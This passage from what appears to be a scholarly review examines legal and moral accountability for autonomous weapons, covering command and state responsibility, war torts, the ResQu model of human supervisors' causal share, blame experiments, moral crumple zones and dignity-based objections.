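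The two sides also disagree about whether a machine's act can count as the crime for which a commander would be responsible. Commanders are responsible only if a subordinate has committed a crime, and a machine lacks the state of mind that a crime requires. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that the outward act is enough. They compare the machine to a soldier whom the law excuses because of his mental condition, since his superior may still be responsible for failing to prevent what he did. Spadaro thinks the comparison fails because such excuses are exceptional among soldiers, whereas no machine could ever have the required state of mind. As the law stands, Spadaro has the better case. To treat the machine as a subordinate, a court would have to drop both the commander's duty to punish and the requirement of a complete crime, which would leave little of the doctrine of command responsibility.

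The commander may also have a human subordinate, such as a sergeant who launched the munition on orders. But the sergeant did not know about the bus either. If he committed no crime, the commander cannot be responsible for one under Article 28.

Spadaro argues that a first malfunction, such as the strike on the first bus, puts both the operator and the superior on notice. The commander may then have to collect reports on the weapon's attacks, train its operators to recognise its faults, or withdraw it until engineers have corrected it. If she sends it out again unchanged, she can no longer claim that nobody could have known. A conviction at the ICC would still not be assured. One wrong strike in a hundred missions shows that another is possible but far from virtually certain, and the commander can be held responsible only if the operator committed a crime.

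### The state, the manufacturer and the weapons review

A state can be responsible without any of its soldiers being guilty. Failing to take precautions is not in itself an international crime, but it can make the state responsible. Under the Protocol, a state that is party to a conflict is responsible for all acts of its armed forces and may have to pay compensation for violations. In *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, Pacholska (2022) considers state responsibility after granting that some military AI may create conceptual problems for individual responsibility. In the bus case, the claimants could argue that the army should have checked for civilian traffic, without having to prove the commander's state of mind.

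The families would still have to show that the strike broke the law. If the intelligence was good and the checks were adequate, the strike may have been a lawful accident for which the state owes nothing. Enforcement is also weak. The families usually cannot sue in an international court themselves, so their own government would have to bring the claim, and the court can hear it only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction.

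A state can pay compensation for an attack without admitting liability, as the United States did after its warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing 290 people. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice, and the two governments settled in 1996. The United States agreed to pay 61.8 million dollars to the victims' families.

Relatives had also sued the government and companies that had helped to build Aegis, the ship's combat system, in American courts. A federal appeals court dismissed the claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). American law preserves the government's immunity for the combat activities of its forces in wartime, and the court held that the manufacturers could not be liable either. American contractors are also generally not liable for a defective design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product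 met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about.

Even without these protections, the families would have to prove that the munition was defective. If the army had ordered software that identified armoured vehicles correctly 98 times out of 100, and the manufacturer had delivered exactly that, the bus would be among the errors the army had agreed to tolerate. To show that a safer design was feasible, the families would need test data that the army probably keeps secret. They would also have to pay experts to interpret the data, while themselves living in or near a war zone.

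Some of that data may come from the legal review of the weapon. Article 36 of the Protocol requires states party to it to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. A serious review would establish what the munition misidentifies as an armoured vehicle, and in what conditions. If reviewers had warned that it misidentifies long civilian vehicles as troop carriers, and the commander had received the warning, she would find it much harder to claim she was unaware of the risk.

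The international lawyer Paola Gaeta has suggested that reviewers might be criminally responsible for seriously neglecting this duty if it binds them as individuals, but this remains speculative. Relatively few states are known to carry out reviews systematically, and they seldom publish the results. A review also assesses the weapon in its expected use, so it cannot show whether this commander should have launched it over this road.

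### Whether the gap is new

*Mind the Gap* (2015), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, argues that autonomous weapons would create an accountability gap. According to the report, commanders and operators would escape criminal liability unless they had deployed the weapon with criminal intent or ignored a danger they knew about, and the immunity of governments and contractors would hinder civil suits. Human Rights Watch renewed the argument in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), which also covers police use of autonomous weapons in peacetime and ties accountability to victims' right to a remedy. Both reports call for new international law.

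Others think existing law is good enough, or at least no worse for autonomous weapons than for soldiers. In a 2023 article, the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller pointed out that the law already leaves many deaths unpunished. A soldier commits no war crime if he fires on a civilian vehicle that he genuinely believes is an enemy tank, or if his normally reliable missile goes astray. According to Heller, an accountability gap created by autonomous weapons would be a concern only if it were larger than the gap with human soldiers alone, and he expects the weapons to misidentify fewer targets.

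The attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, supports his point about human soldiers. On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship fired for about half an hour on a trauma hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières, killing 42 people. Humans were involved at every stage. According to the American military's investigation, the crew intended to strike a building that the Taliban had seized, but the coordinates they received led them to an open field. They then mistook the hospital, a large building nearby, for the one described to them. They had taken off without a list of protected sites. Staff at headquarters had the list and received the hospital's coordinates before the attack, but did not connect the two.

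The investigators found that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. They attributed this to human error, made worse by faulty procedures and equipment, and concluded that the attack was not a war crime because nobody had meant to attack a hospital. Sixteen service members, including a general, received administrative or disciplinary sanctions such as reprimands and removal from command, but nobody faced criminal charges. The United States offered condolence payments of about $6,000 for each person killed, as a gesture of sympathy rather than legal compensation.

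Kunduz makes it difficult to argue that a human in the loop guarantees punishment, but human involvement still helped investigators assign responsibility. They could question the crew and the headquarters staff, establish what each person had believed, and discipline them for particular failures. If a munition had selected the hospital, investigators could still have examined the planning, but they would have had nobody to ask why the building was mistaken for the target.

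Bo accepts that unpunished mistakes show a gap already exists, but she denies that it is inevitable. She suspects that armies use the word "mistake" to hide failures of the whole targeting process. She also doubts that anyone can make Heller's comparison, because good statistics on human targeting errors are lacking. The same objection applies to anyone who claims that autonomous weapons would widen the gap.

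### War torts

To close part of the gap, the American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed "war torts" in 2016. A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer owes compensation. Under her proposal, states would be liable for serious violations of humanitarian law involving autonomous weapons, even if nobody had acted with criminal intent. The law of armed conflict, she wrote in a sentence that Bo quotes, "has a built-in accountability gap". By 2022 she had extended the proposal to other weapons, and a state would pay for the civilian harm it caused in war whether or not the attack broke the law.

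This would remove most of the obstacles for the children's families. They would have to show that the munition killed their relatives and identify the state that launched it, but they would not have to show that anyone was reckless or that the software was defective. The state would also have a financial reason to buy weapons that make fewer mistakes and to keep them away from roads that civilians use. However, the scheme depends on states agreeing to pay for harm that they do not currently have to pay for, and those that fight most often would have the most to lose.

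The main objection is that a criminal conviction publicly declares that someone did wrong, while a payment without fault deliberately avoids that question. Human Rights Watch made this objection to no-fault compensation in 2015. A rich state might also come to treat dead civilians as a running cost of its weapons. The objection is a good reason not to let war torts replace prosecution when someone has committed a crime, and Crootof proposes them as an addition to it. The objection is weaker in the bus case as first described, because if nobody committed a crime, refusing to compensate the families would not produce a conviction.

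### What a supervisor adds

Now suppose the munition has a video link and a supervisor who can call off its attacks. Ten seconds before impact, he sees children at the windows of the bus and does nothing. Unlike the commander, the supervisor knew what was about to happen because he was watching, so a court would no longer have to decide whether recklessness is enough.

The supervisor would be on trial for failing to act. His failure to call off the attack breached the duty to take precautions, but that breach is not in itself a war crime. A prosecutor would have to argue that he committed the crime of attacking civilians by letting the attack continue. Bo explains that most national legal systems allow this argument if the accused had a duty to prevent the harm, and that the Protocol supports it for grave breaches. The Rome Statute is less clear because its drafters deleted a general provision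 on omissions.

The supervisor must also have been able to stop the attack. The Asser Institute's *New publication failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* (2023), a summary of another article by Bo, compares a supervisor who fails to stop an attack to a person who could easily have saved someone from drowning and chose not to. The comparison does not fit if the video arrived too late or the abort command did not work, because the supervisor could not have stopped the attack.

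Supervision can also leave a record of the decision. Video, radio messages and a log of who approved or allowed the strike would help a court establish what the supervisor knew and when. A disciplinary board could also use this record to punish the supervisor for inattention, even if no prosecutor could prove a crime.

Armies can create part of this record before an attack. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they want if they can no longer decide for themselves. Officers would study a weapon's behaviour in trials and simulations, slowed down or sped up so that people can follow, and record in advance what they authorise it to do. A directive for the munition might show whether anyone had asked about school traffic. It would document what the officers expected to find on the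 road, but they could not use it to detect a bus that had just turned onto that road.

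## How much a human supervisor decides and who is blamed

The supervisor in the bus case could see the children and had ten seconds to act. Suppose instead that his screen shows only a marker on a map, the label "armoured vehicle" and a button to approve the strike. He presses the button and the children die. He had no way of knowing that the label was wrong, so although his approval seems to close the responsibility gap, it may only have given the public someone to blame.

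Researchers who study automation distinguish between two kinds of responsibility. *Role responsibility* consists of the duties an organisation gives someone, such as approving strikes. *Causal responsibility* is how much that person's actions affect what happens. An army can assign role responsibility in a job description, but a supervisor's causal responsibility depends on what they can see, how well they can judge it and how good the machine already is.

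### Measuring the supervisor's share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a way to calculate causal responsibility, with autonomous weapons as their main example. They define the human's share of responsibility for an outcome as

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the outcome, such as "fire" or "hold", and Y is the machine's information, including its classification of the target. H is Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the outcome before anything is known, and H(Z | Y), which Douer and Meyer write as H(Z/Y), is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. The model attributes this remainder to the human. The share is 0 if the machine's information determines the outcome, and 1 if the outcome is independent of it.

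Suppose a machine recommends "fire" half the time and "hold" half the time, and a supervisor makes the final decision. If he always follows the recommendation, the outcome can be predicted from it with certainty, so his share of the decision is 0. If he decides independently of the machine and fires half the time, knowing the recommendation does not help predict the outcome, so his share is 1.

Now suppose he follows the machine but reverses a random 5% of its recommendations. "Fire" and "hold" are still equally likely overall, so H(Z) is 1 bit. The remaining uncertainty is

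H(Z | Y) = −0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.29 bits

and his share is about 0.29. These random reversals count as a contribution, although they do nothing to improve the decisions.

The score measures causal influence, not good judgement, so a much better supervisor could get the same one. If the machine is wrong in 5% of its "fire" recommendations and 5% of its "hold" recommendations, and the supervisor reverses exactly those, his share is also 0.29. If engineers then reduce the error rate to 1%, his share falls to 0.08, even though he still corrects every mistake. A supervisor who ignores the machine and tosses a coin scores 1.

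Douer and Meyer suggest that the measure can also show how meaningful human control is, because they assume that meaningful control requires some causal responsibility. The measure correctly gives 0 to a supervisor who approves everything, but it would also give 0 to an attentive supervisor of a machine that happens to make no mistakes, because he never needs to intervene. A low score is therefore a reason to examine the supervisor's role, but it does not prove that he could not have stopped a bad attack.

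### What the model predicts for weapons

In Douer and Meyer's weapon example, the machine and the supervisor both have to distinguish targets from look-alikes. They observe different properties, such as an object's appearance and its electromagnetic signature. Their *detection sensitivity* (d′) measures how well each can tell targets from look-alikes. It is the distance between the average readings for the two, in standard deviations. The supervisor knows how reliable the machine is, combines its classification with his own observation in the best possible way, and makes the final decision.

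Even so, the supervisor may contribute little, because a rational supervisor defers to a machine that is much better than he is. His share falls below 20% when the machine is more than twice as sensitive as he is, and is close to 0 when it is more than three times as sensitive. If the two are equally sensitive, his share is between 40% and 60% when both are good at the task, and between 60% and 80% when both are poor at it.

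The supervisor's share also depends on whether he and the machine's designers care about the same things. A supervisor who thinks wrongful strikes are much worse than the designers assumed will demand stronger evidence before firing. In one of Douer and Meyer's calculations, where the machine is three times as sensitive as the supervisor, his share is below 10% when the two require similar evidence, but between 40% and 50% when their thresholds differ by more than a factor of ten.

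In the model, putting the supervisor in the loop instead of on the loop doesn't change the result, because he has the same information and the final word either way. But the model leaves out time, and a supervisor on the loop may not have enough time to intervene. It also assumes that the abilities of human and machine stay the same, which is doubtful in a war where the enemy changes its tactics.

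Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". Their model supports the weaker claim that the demand is not enough. In the model, the human has a substantial share of the responsibility when he has good independent information, which armies can sometimes provide.

### Experiments on actual and felt responsibility

People do not always combine information in the best way, so *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared the model with the behaviour of students at Tel Aviv University. The 60 participants in the first experiment played quality inspectors in a factory. On each trial they saw a rectangle and decided whether it represented an intact or a defective item. Defective items tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green light showed a computer's classification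 of the same item.

The lengths overlapped a great deal for half the participants (d′ = 1) and much less for the other half (d′ = 2.3). Everyone completed 100 trials with each of two computer systems, one that classified 69% of items correctly and one that classified 87% correctly. Participants earned one point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item, and lost two for accepting a defective item.

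| Participants' own ability | Computer system | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Low | More accurate | 12% | 46% |
| High | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| High | More accurate | 47% | 60% |

The predictions were fairly close except for participants with low ability who used the more accurate system. These participants relied on their own judgement far more than they should have, which made their results worse than if they had just followed the light.

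The second experiment had 30 participants, all with low ability, who used two systems that were equally good at telling items apart. One used the threshold that was best for the participants. The other flagged almost every defective item but also 65% of the intact ones. As the model predicted, participants relied much less on the system with many false alarms. Their measured share was 85% with that system (predicted 73%) and 43% with the other (predicted 12%).

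After using each system, participants rated how much they had contributed, on a scale from 1 to 7. In the first experiment, participants with low ability rated their contribution at 2.5 on average with the more accurate system and 4.3 with the less accurate one. Across the six combinations of participant group and system in the two experiments, average felt responsibility correlated strongly with the measured share (0.94), and the measured share correlated even more strongly with the predicted share (0.98). These correlations come from only six averages, and a high correlation doesn't rule out large errors, as the gap between 12% and 46% shows.

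Participants also rated whether a person using the system "remains responsible for the classification process". Those with low ability gave an average rating of 4.3 for the more accurate system, although they had rated their own contribution at 2.5. Douer and Meyer emphasise that the two sets of ratings rose and fell together, and the raw numbers are hard to compare because the questions were worded differently. Still, the answers suggest that people may consider someone responsible for a task even when they think the machine did most of it.

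No lives were at stake in the experiments with rectangles, and participants learned after every trial whether they had been right, whereas a weapon's supervisor may never find out. The experiments are therefore better evidence that a human's influence varies with the quality of the machine than they are of how large that influence would be in combat.

### Average influence and a particular attack

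Even an accurate ResQu score would not determine who is to blame for the bus, because it is an average over many decisions. Douer and Meyer contrast ResQu with an earlier model of responsibility for particular outcomes. That model gives each person a score of 1/(N + 1), where N is the fewest other things that would have had to be different for that person's choice to change the outcome.

A supervisor whose approval is necessary scores 1 for every strike he approves, because refusing would have prevented it. If two officers must both object to stop a strike and neither does, each scores 1/2, because one officer's objection would have mattered only if the other had objected too.

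The supervisor who approves everything therefore scores 0 on one measure, because he has no influence on the pattern of attacks beyond what the machine recommends, and 1 on the other, because he could have stopped any one of them. We can't tell from these scores whether he deserves blame. If he had clear video of the bus and time to look at it, he could have done better, and his habit of deferring to the machine is no excuse. If he had only the label "armoured vehicle", he could still have refused the strike, but he had no more reason to refuse this one than any other. A supervisor can close a responsibility gap in the first case, but in the second, having a supervisor mainly means that there is someone to name in the report.

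### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes accidents in which the nearest human operator is blamed despite having had limited control over what happened. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to absorb the impact and protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

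One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and a junior pilot raised the nose when he needed to lower it. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. At the steepest angles the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning, so when a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. Airbus knew the sensors could ice up and was starting to replace them, but this aircraft still had the old ones. American news reports focused on the pilots.

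Elish argues that the rules for certifying autopilots encourage blaming the pilot. Under those rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so if the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed. The same could happen to the supervisor of a weapon that needs human approval for each attack. If the weapon struck a school bus, its manufacturer could say that the weapon only recommended the target and that the supervisor decided to strike.

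Elish found a similar pattern after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had misclassified the woman, and the car's built-in emergency braking was disabled while Uber's system was driving. Within days the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault but that the safety driver might face charges. There were also reports that the driver had been streaming a television programme.

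The operators in these cases were partly at fault. Elish accepts that the Air France pilots had enough information to recover, and a safety driver who watches television is neglecting her job. But Elish argues that the focus on their mistakes drew attention away from the people who designed the systems and gave the operators an unrealistic task. Her examples are a few well-known accidents, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

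She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s after technicians entered commands in a particular rapid sequence. The press blamed the computer, not the technicians. The screen had wrongly indicated that the machine had not delivered the dose, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. An army that keeps good records and investigates before naming a culprit may therefore be able to protect its supervisors from unfair blame.

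*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on lessons from past technological disasters, describes the same shift in medicine. In its example, a chatbot recommends medicines a patient should not take, and people blame the nurse whose job it was to check. According to *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), military operators who carry the blame for a failure of the whole system can suffer *moral injury*, a lasting psychological harm. Some may have understood what was happening but felt like cogs in a machine, while others may have had too little time or the wrong information.

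### Whom people blame in experiments

Elish relied mainly on news coverage and accident reports, but researchers have also asked people directly whom they blame. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, based an experiment on Sparrow's story of the aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers. They recruited 398 people online and analysed the answers of 307 (103 in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany). In their version, a general had sent the aircraft to attack a metal factory. The pilot was an experienced human for some participants and an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions" for others. Participants then rated how wrong the bombing was, and how responsible the pilot and the general were, on scales from 1 to 7.

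Participants judged the bombing about equally wrong in both versions. Kneer and Christen found that people were quite willing to hold the AI system morally responsible, although Sparrow had expected them to resist this. Participants also partly excused the humans involved. This is the opposite of a moral crumple zone, since some of the blame moves from a human to the machine. The danger instead is that a commander or manufacturer who deserves blame could escape it by pointing to the AI.

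The general in this story sent the aircraft but did not supervise the attack. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* reports a more direct test of the effect of supervision. Participants considered the supervisor of a supervised AI or robot more responsible, and more deserving of punishment, than the supervisor of a fully autonomous one. When the machine was supervised, they assigned less responsibility and punishment to the other parties who might be legally liable.

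That shift may be fair if the supervisor really had more control. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* summarises the philosopher Sven Nyholm's view that humans should be responsible for what an automated car does because they set its goals and supervise and manage it. But people also blame supervisors who could not have done better, as the study *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* found.

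The prospect of blame may also affect what supervisors do. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes an experiment about a drone strike that would prevent a terrorist attack but endanger a child. Participants held a human pilot far more responsible for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either choice. If the public judges weapon supervisors the same way, a supervisor who wants to avoid blame has a reason to let a doubtful attack go ahead.

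## The argument that a decision to kill needs a moral agent

Many people would object to an autonomous weapon even if it struck only lawful targets and investigators could always name a responsible officer. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, in a statement that Danaher quotes in *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), said that letting machines make life-or-death decisions "crosses a fundamental moral line". It explained that robots would lack the judgement to tell soldiers from civilians or to assess proportionality. This explanation doesn't quite fit the claim, because if the line is fundamental, a machine with better judgement would still cross it.

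Statements like this combine three arguments, and refuting one may not refute the others. The first is that nobody can reduce moral judgement to rules, so a machine cannot weigh civilian harm against military advantage. The second is that whoever decides to kill must act for the right reasons, which a machine cannot do even when it picks the right target. The third is that killing a person by machine denies them the respect due to every human being.

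### Whether anyone can write moral judgement down

The American philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Jay Strawser made the argument about rules in 2015. Danaher reconstructs it as two premises and a conclusion.

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if someone can codify that judgement, which means reducing it to an exhaustive list of principles.
2. Nobody can codify moral judgement.
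3. Therefore machines cannot exercise moral judgement.

A hypothetical proportionality decision shows why the second premise is plausible. A munition finds a rocket launcher parked beside a bakery. Its sensors detect six people in the bakery, and its software predicts that a strike would kill them all. Its programmers have set it to allow up to six civilian deaths for destroying a launcher.

Whether six deaths would be excessive depends on more than the launcher and the bakery. *Robots and respect* (Sparrow, 2016) lists some of the other relevant facts, including the military advantage of destroying the target, other ways of attacking it or of achieving the same objective, the weapons available, and the consequences of waiting. Six deaths may be proportionate if the launcher is about to fire at a crowded railway station, but almost certainly not if it has run out of rockets and will be driving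 through empty country within the hour.

The programmers could add a clause for each of these situations, but they would never finish. The philosopher John McDowell argued in 1979 that however subtle a moral code was, cases would turn up in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that general principles play any part in moral judgement.

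Proportionality requires a judgement of value as well as an estimate of harm. Somebody has to decide how many civilian deaths the military advantage would justify, and the law sets no ratio. Two conscientious officers could agree on every fact about the launcher and the bakery and still disagree about whether to strike.

The argument applies only when a decision involves weighing competing considerations. Sparrow thinks commanders might be able to guarantee before launch that destroying any military object in a carefully chosen area would be justified. A weapon that hunts submarines in an empty stretch of ocean would never have to make the decision about the bakery. It might still fail to recognise that a crew had surrendered or that a vessel was too badly damaged to be a threat, and Sparrow considers these problems hard even in a restricted area.

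### Whether learning systems escape the argument

The first premise assumes that programmers must spell out the principles a machine follows. Danaher objects that a learning system can infer its own principles from a large set of sample cases. To build a system that judges proportionality without anyone having to state the rule, engineers might collect thousands of real or invented strikes, ask officers for a verdict on each, and train the system to predict their verdict on a new one.

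This refutes the premise as stated. People recognise faces without being able to say how, and machines have learned to do it from examples. But proportionality is harder to learn this way, because a photograph of a tank has a correct label, while the strike on the bakery has only the verdicts of the officers who considered it. Where the officers disagreed, the engineers would have to choose whose verdict to use. Humans would still make the value judgement, but earlier, and without knowing about this bakery. McDowell's worry also applies in a new form, since a system trained on past strikes is likely to be least reliable when a strike is unlike any in its training data.

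Purves, Jenkins and Strawser believe that no computer could ever exercise moral judgement. They do not settle what moral judgement requires, but suggest consciousness, practical wisdom, and the ability to revise one's principles and intuitions in light of each other as possibilities. Danaher replies that claims about what artificial intelligence can never do have tended to turn out false. He would not rely on such a claim to persuade governments to give up a weapon.

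The codifiability argument therefore cannot show in advance that machines will always judge proportionality badly. If a learning system eventually reached the same conclusions as careful officers about unfamiliar strikes, the only remaining objection would be that it had not really judged anything, which is an objection about the reasons for which a machine acts.

### Killing for the right reasons

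Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argue that it would be wrong to let a machine decide to kill even if it chose the same targets a good soldier would.

1. Whoever decides to kill a person in war should do so for the reasons that make the killing right.
2. A machine cannot act for reasons, because it has no attitudes and so cannot treat any fact as a reason.
3. Therefore there is something wrong with letting a machine decide to kill, even when its decisions are correct.

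They support the first premise with the example of a soldier who has no moral feeling. He obeys the law of war and takes no pleasure in killing, but he does not treat the fact that his bullet will end someone's life as a reason for or against firing. Most people would be uneasy about sending him to war, and probably more uneasy about sending a soldier who follows the same rules but kills because he hates the enemy's race. Since both men do only what a better soldier would have done, the unease must be about why they do it.

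Purves and his co-authors acknowledge that armies cannot screen out every such recruit. But they see an important difference between tolerating a few and deliberately raising an army of them, and they think that fielding autonomous weapons on a large scale would be more like raising such an army.

In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), Robillard applies the dilemma he poses for Sparrow to this argument too. If a weapon were an agent in Robillard's sense, it would be "able to guide itself in response to moral and epistemic reasons", so the second premise would be false of it. If the weapon is not an agent, the reasons that matter are those of the people behind it, as with an artillery shell, and these may be good ones.

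Robillard's objection weakens the analogy with the soldier. The soldier is disturbing partly because he lacks the moral feeling a person should have, whereas a machine lacks it in the way that a rifle does. Still, the people who launch a weapon have only general reasons. A commander who sends a munition to destroy rocket launchers has a good reason to destroy launchers, but she has formed no view about the one beside the bakery. The dispute is over whether each killing needs its own reason or whether her general reason is enough. The example of the soldier does not settle this, because he chooses his targets one at a time.

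Human soldiers often fall short of the standard too, killing out of fear or anger, or because someone ordered them to. Young, in *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill* (2022), argues that a weapon incapable of acting for the wrong reason is morally preferable to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. On the basis of reasons alone, he would prefer human troops only if they were ideal soldiers. His argument works well against the example of the racist soldier, whose motive is bad, but less well against the example of the soldier without moral feeling, whose fault is that he lacks a motive, as the weapon does.

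### Whether fewer deaths could outweigh the wrong

Danaher uses invented figures to show the harm that insisting on good reasons can do. A human soldier has sound moral judgement but is slow and often mistaken about the facts, so he selects a morally inappropriate target 20% of the time. A machine with no moral judgement does so 5% of the time. Over a hundred attacks, an army that insists on the soldier accepts fifteen more wrongful attacks so that the other eighty are done for good reasons, even though his good motives don't help the people he attacks by mistake.

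Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept much of this. They think the absence of right reasons always counts against using an autonomous weapon, but that other considerations can outweigh it, perhaps including a large enough reduction in mistakes. Their argument therefore supports a strong presumption against the weapons but not an absolute ban.

Sparrow objects to comparing death tolls. A soldier who deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse himself by saying that other soldiers kill three. It is reasonable to demand that each soldier obey the law perfectly because each could, even though soldiers seldom do. Sparrow thinks that fielding a machine while expecting it to break the rules sometimes is reasonable only if the number of civilian deaths is all that matters.

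He is right about the soldier's excuse, but a commander choosing between a platoon and a machine is in a different position. If she knows the record of both, she can expect wrongful deaths whichever she sends. She can give weight to the number of those deaths without believing that only the number matters.

Some defenders of robotic weapons appeal to the wishes of the civilians at risk. Brian Williams argues that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which were far more destructive. Sparrow answers that a choice between two threats is closer to coercion than to consent. That seems correct, so the civilians have not waived any claim against the attacker. But if the attacker will fight there anyway, the civilians' preference is still a reason to choose the less dangerous weapon.

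### Dignity and respect

Campaigners have a tactical reason to rely on dignity. Rosert and Sauer note in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* that if the objection to autonomous weapons is that they cannot distinguish civilians from combatants, the weapons become acceptable once they can make that distinction.

Heyns made dignity prominent at the United Nations with his 2013 report. *Killed by Robot or Human* (Perišić, 2025) reports that he wrote that autonomous weapons lack "human judgment, common sense, appreciation of the larger picture" and an understanding of the intentions behind people's actions. He also thought that compassion and intuition should play a part in life-and-death decisions. A human may or may not show these qualities, but a machine certainly will not. A 2018 post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, *Autonomous weapon systems*, quotes Heyns as calling the use of unmanned systems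 to deliver force in law enforcement an "affront to human dignity".

The philosopher Peter Asaro likewise holds that lethal force should result only from a deliberate human decision. He argues that the law of war presupposes human combatants, who must interpret a situation at several levels to identify legitimate targets. Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn compare an autonomous weapon to a mousetrap, which kills whatever has certain characteristics and behaves in a certain way. They think setting such a trap for people strips those people of their dignity.

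"Dignity" here usually has Immanuel Kant's sense of an unconditional worth that every human being has and cannot lose. Enemy soldiers have it as much as civilians do, though Dieter Birnbacher thinks only civilians' dignity could plausibly be at risk, because soldiers know what to expect and are "part of the game". If nobody can lose this worth, a weapon cannot destroy it. The complaint must be that someone has treated a person as if they lacked it, and a critic needs to explain what that treatment consists of. Lim (2019), in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, warns that merely asserting that the weapons threaten dignity begs the question.

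Sparrow offered an explanation in 2016, based on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's work on the morality of war. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. People owe each other respect as persons, even in war.
2. An attack is compatible with this respect only if the attacker relates to the target as a person and acknowledges what makes them a legitimate target.
3. When an autonomous weapon selects a target, no one relates to the target in this way.
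4. Therefore the attack fails to respect the target, even if killing them is lawful.

Nagel wrote that an intentional act towards another person should "manifest an attitude to him rather than just to the situation". A soldier who shoots a sentry has at least recognised him as an enemy on guard. Sparrow argues that if a machine shoots the sentry, in a sense nobody decided whether he should live or die.

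### Missiles, mines and mortars

Sparrow himself points out a difficulty with the third premise, which treats the weapon as the killer. If the weapon is only a tool, it is the officer launching it who must show respect, and she has an attitude toward the people she intends to kill. She does not know who they will be, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away. When a soldier lays a mine, it may not yet be determined who will step on it.

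In *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to Sparrow's article of the same title, Jenkins and Purves call the distinction between autonomous weapons and widely accepted ones "illusory". They add that sending autonomous weapons is consistent with respect if sending soldiers would be permissible and the weapons would kill fewer civilians. Both had helped to write the argument about right reasons, so they were unlikely to be looking for ways to defend the weapons.

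Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry*, similarly argues that the person who programs a weapon to attack enemy soldiers decides that enemy soldiers will die, which he calls the macro-choice. The weapon makes only the micro-choice of which soldier in the area to attack. A mortar operator who fires at an enemy position also doesn't decide which soldier dies, and the soldier who is killed was simply in the wrong place. If the mortar does not violate that soldier's dignity, Leveringhaus sees no reason to think that an autonomous weapon does.

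A defender of the dignity argument could condemn the older weapons too. Sparrow notes that many people are uneasy about mines and anonymous killing at long range. But ruling out missiles and mortars would rule out most modern warfare. Leveringhaus concludes that either all of these ways of killing threaten dignity, which would be an argument for pacifism, or none of them do.

Sparrow responds by resting the case on convention. Mutilating a corpse causes no suffering, yet it is a war crime because it expresses contempt for the dead person. Societies differ over what counts as mutilation, but the duty to respect the dead is the same in all of them. Sparrow takes the public's hostility to killer robots as a sign that, by current conventions, sending a robot to kill people treats them "like vermin". He prefers this basis for a ban to the claim that such weapons are inherently indiscriminate.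 In a rejoinder, *Robots as “Evil Means”* (2016), he observes that even anti-personnel mines can be used in marked areas fenced off from civilians.

This avoids the comparison with missiles, because people may regard robots differently, but it also makes the objection much weaker. If people grew used to autonomous weapons, using them would no longer express contempt. And someone who does not already find them disrespectful is given no reason to, except that other people do.

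### The victim's dignity and the killer's attitude

The dignity argument combines an objection to what happens to the victim with an objection to what the killer lacks. The first is hard to sustain on its own, because a soldier hit by a missile from an autonomous aircraft dies in the same way as one hit by the same missile from a piloted helicopter. Burri (2018), in *What Is the Moral Problem with Killer Robots*, denies that a targeting decision is always morally flawed simply because a machine made it.

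A comparison with a lion supports her. Being killed by a lion is a terrible death, but the lion does not insult its victim, because it is incapable of respecting anyone. The same is true of a weapon without attitudes. But a ruler who throws prisoners to the lions does show contempt for them, though the lions do not. To judge whether an autonomous attack is disrespectful, we therefore have to look at the people who chose to make it and why they let a machine select the targets.

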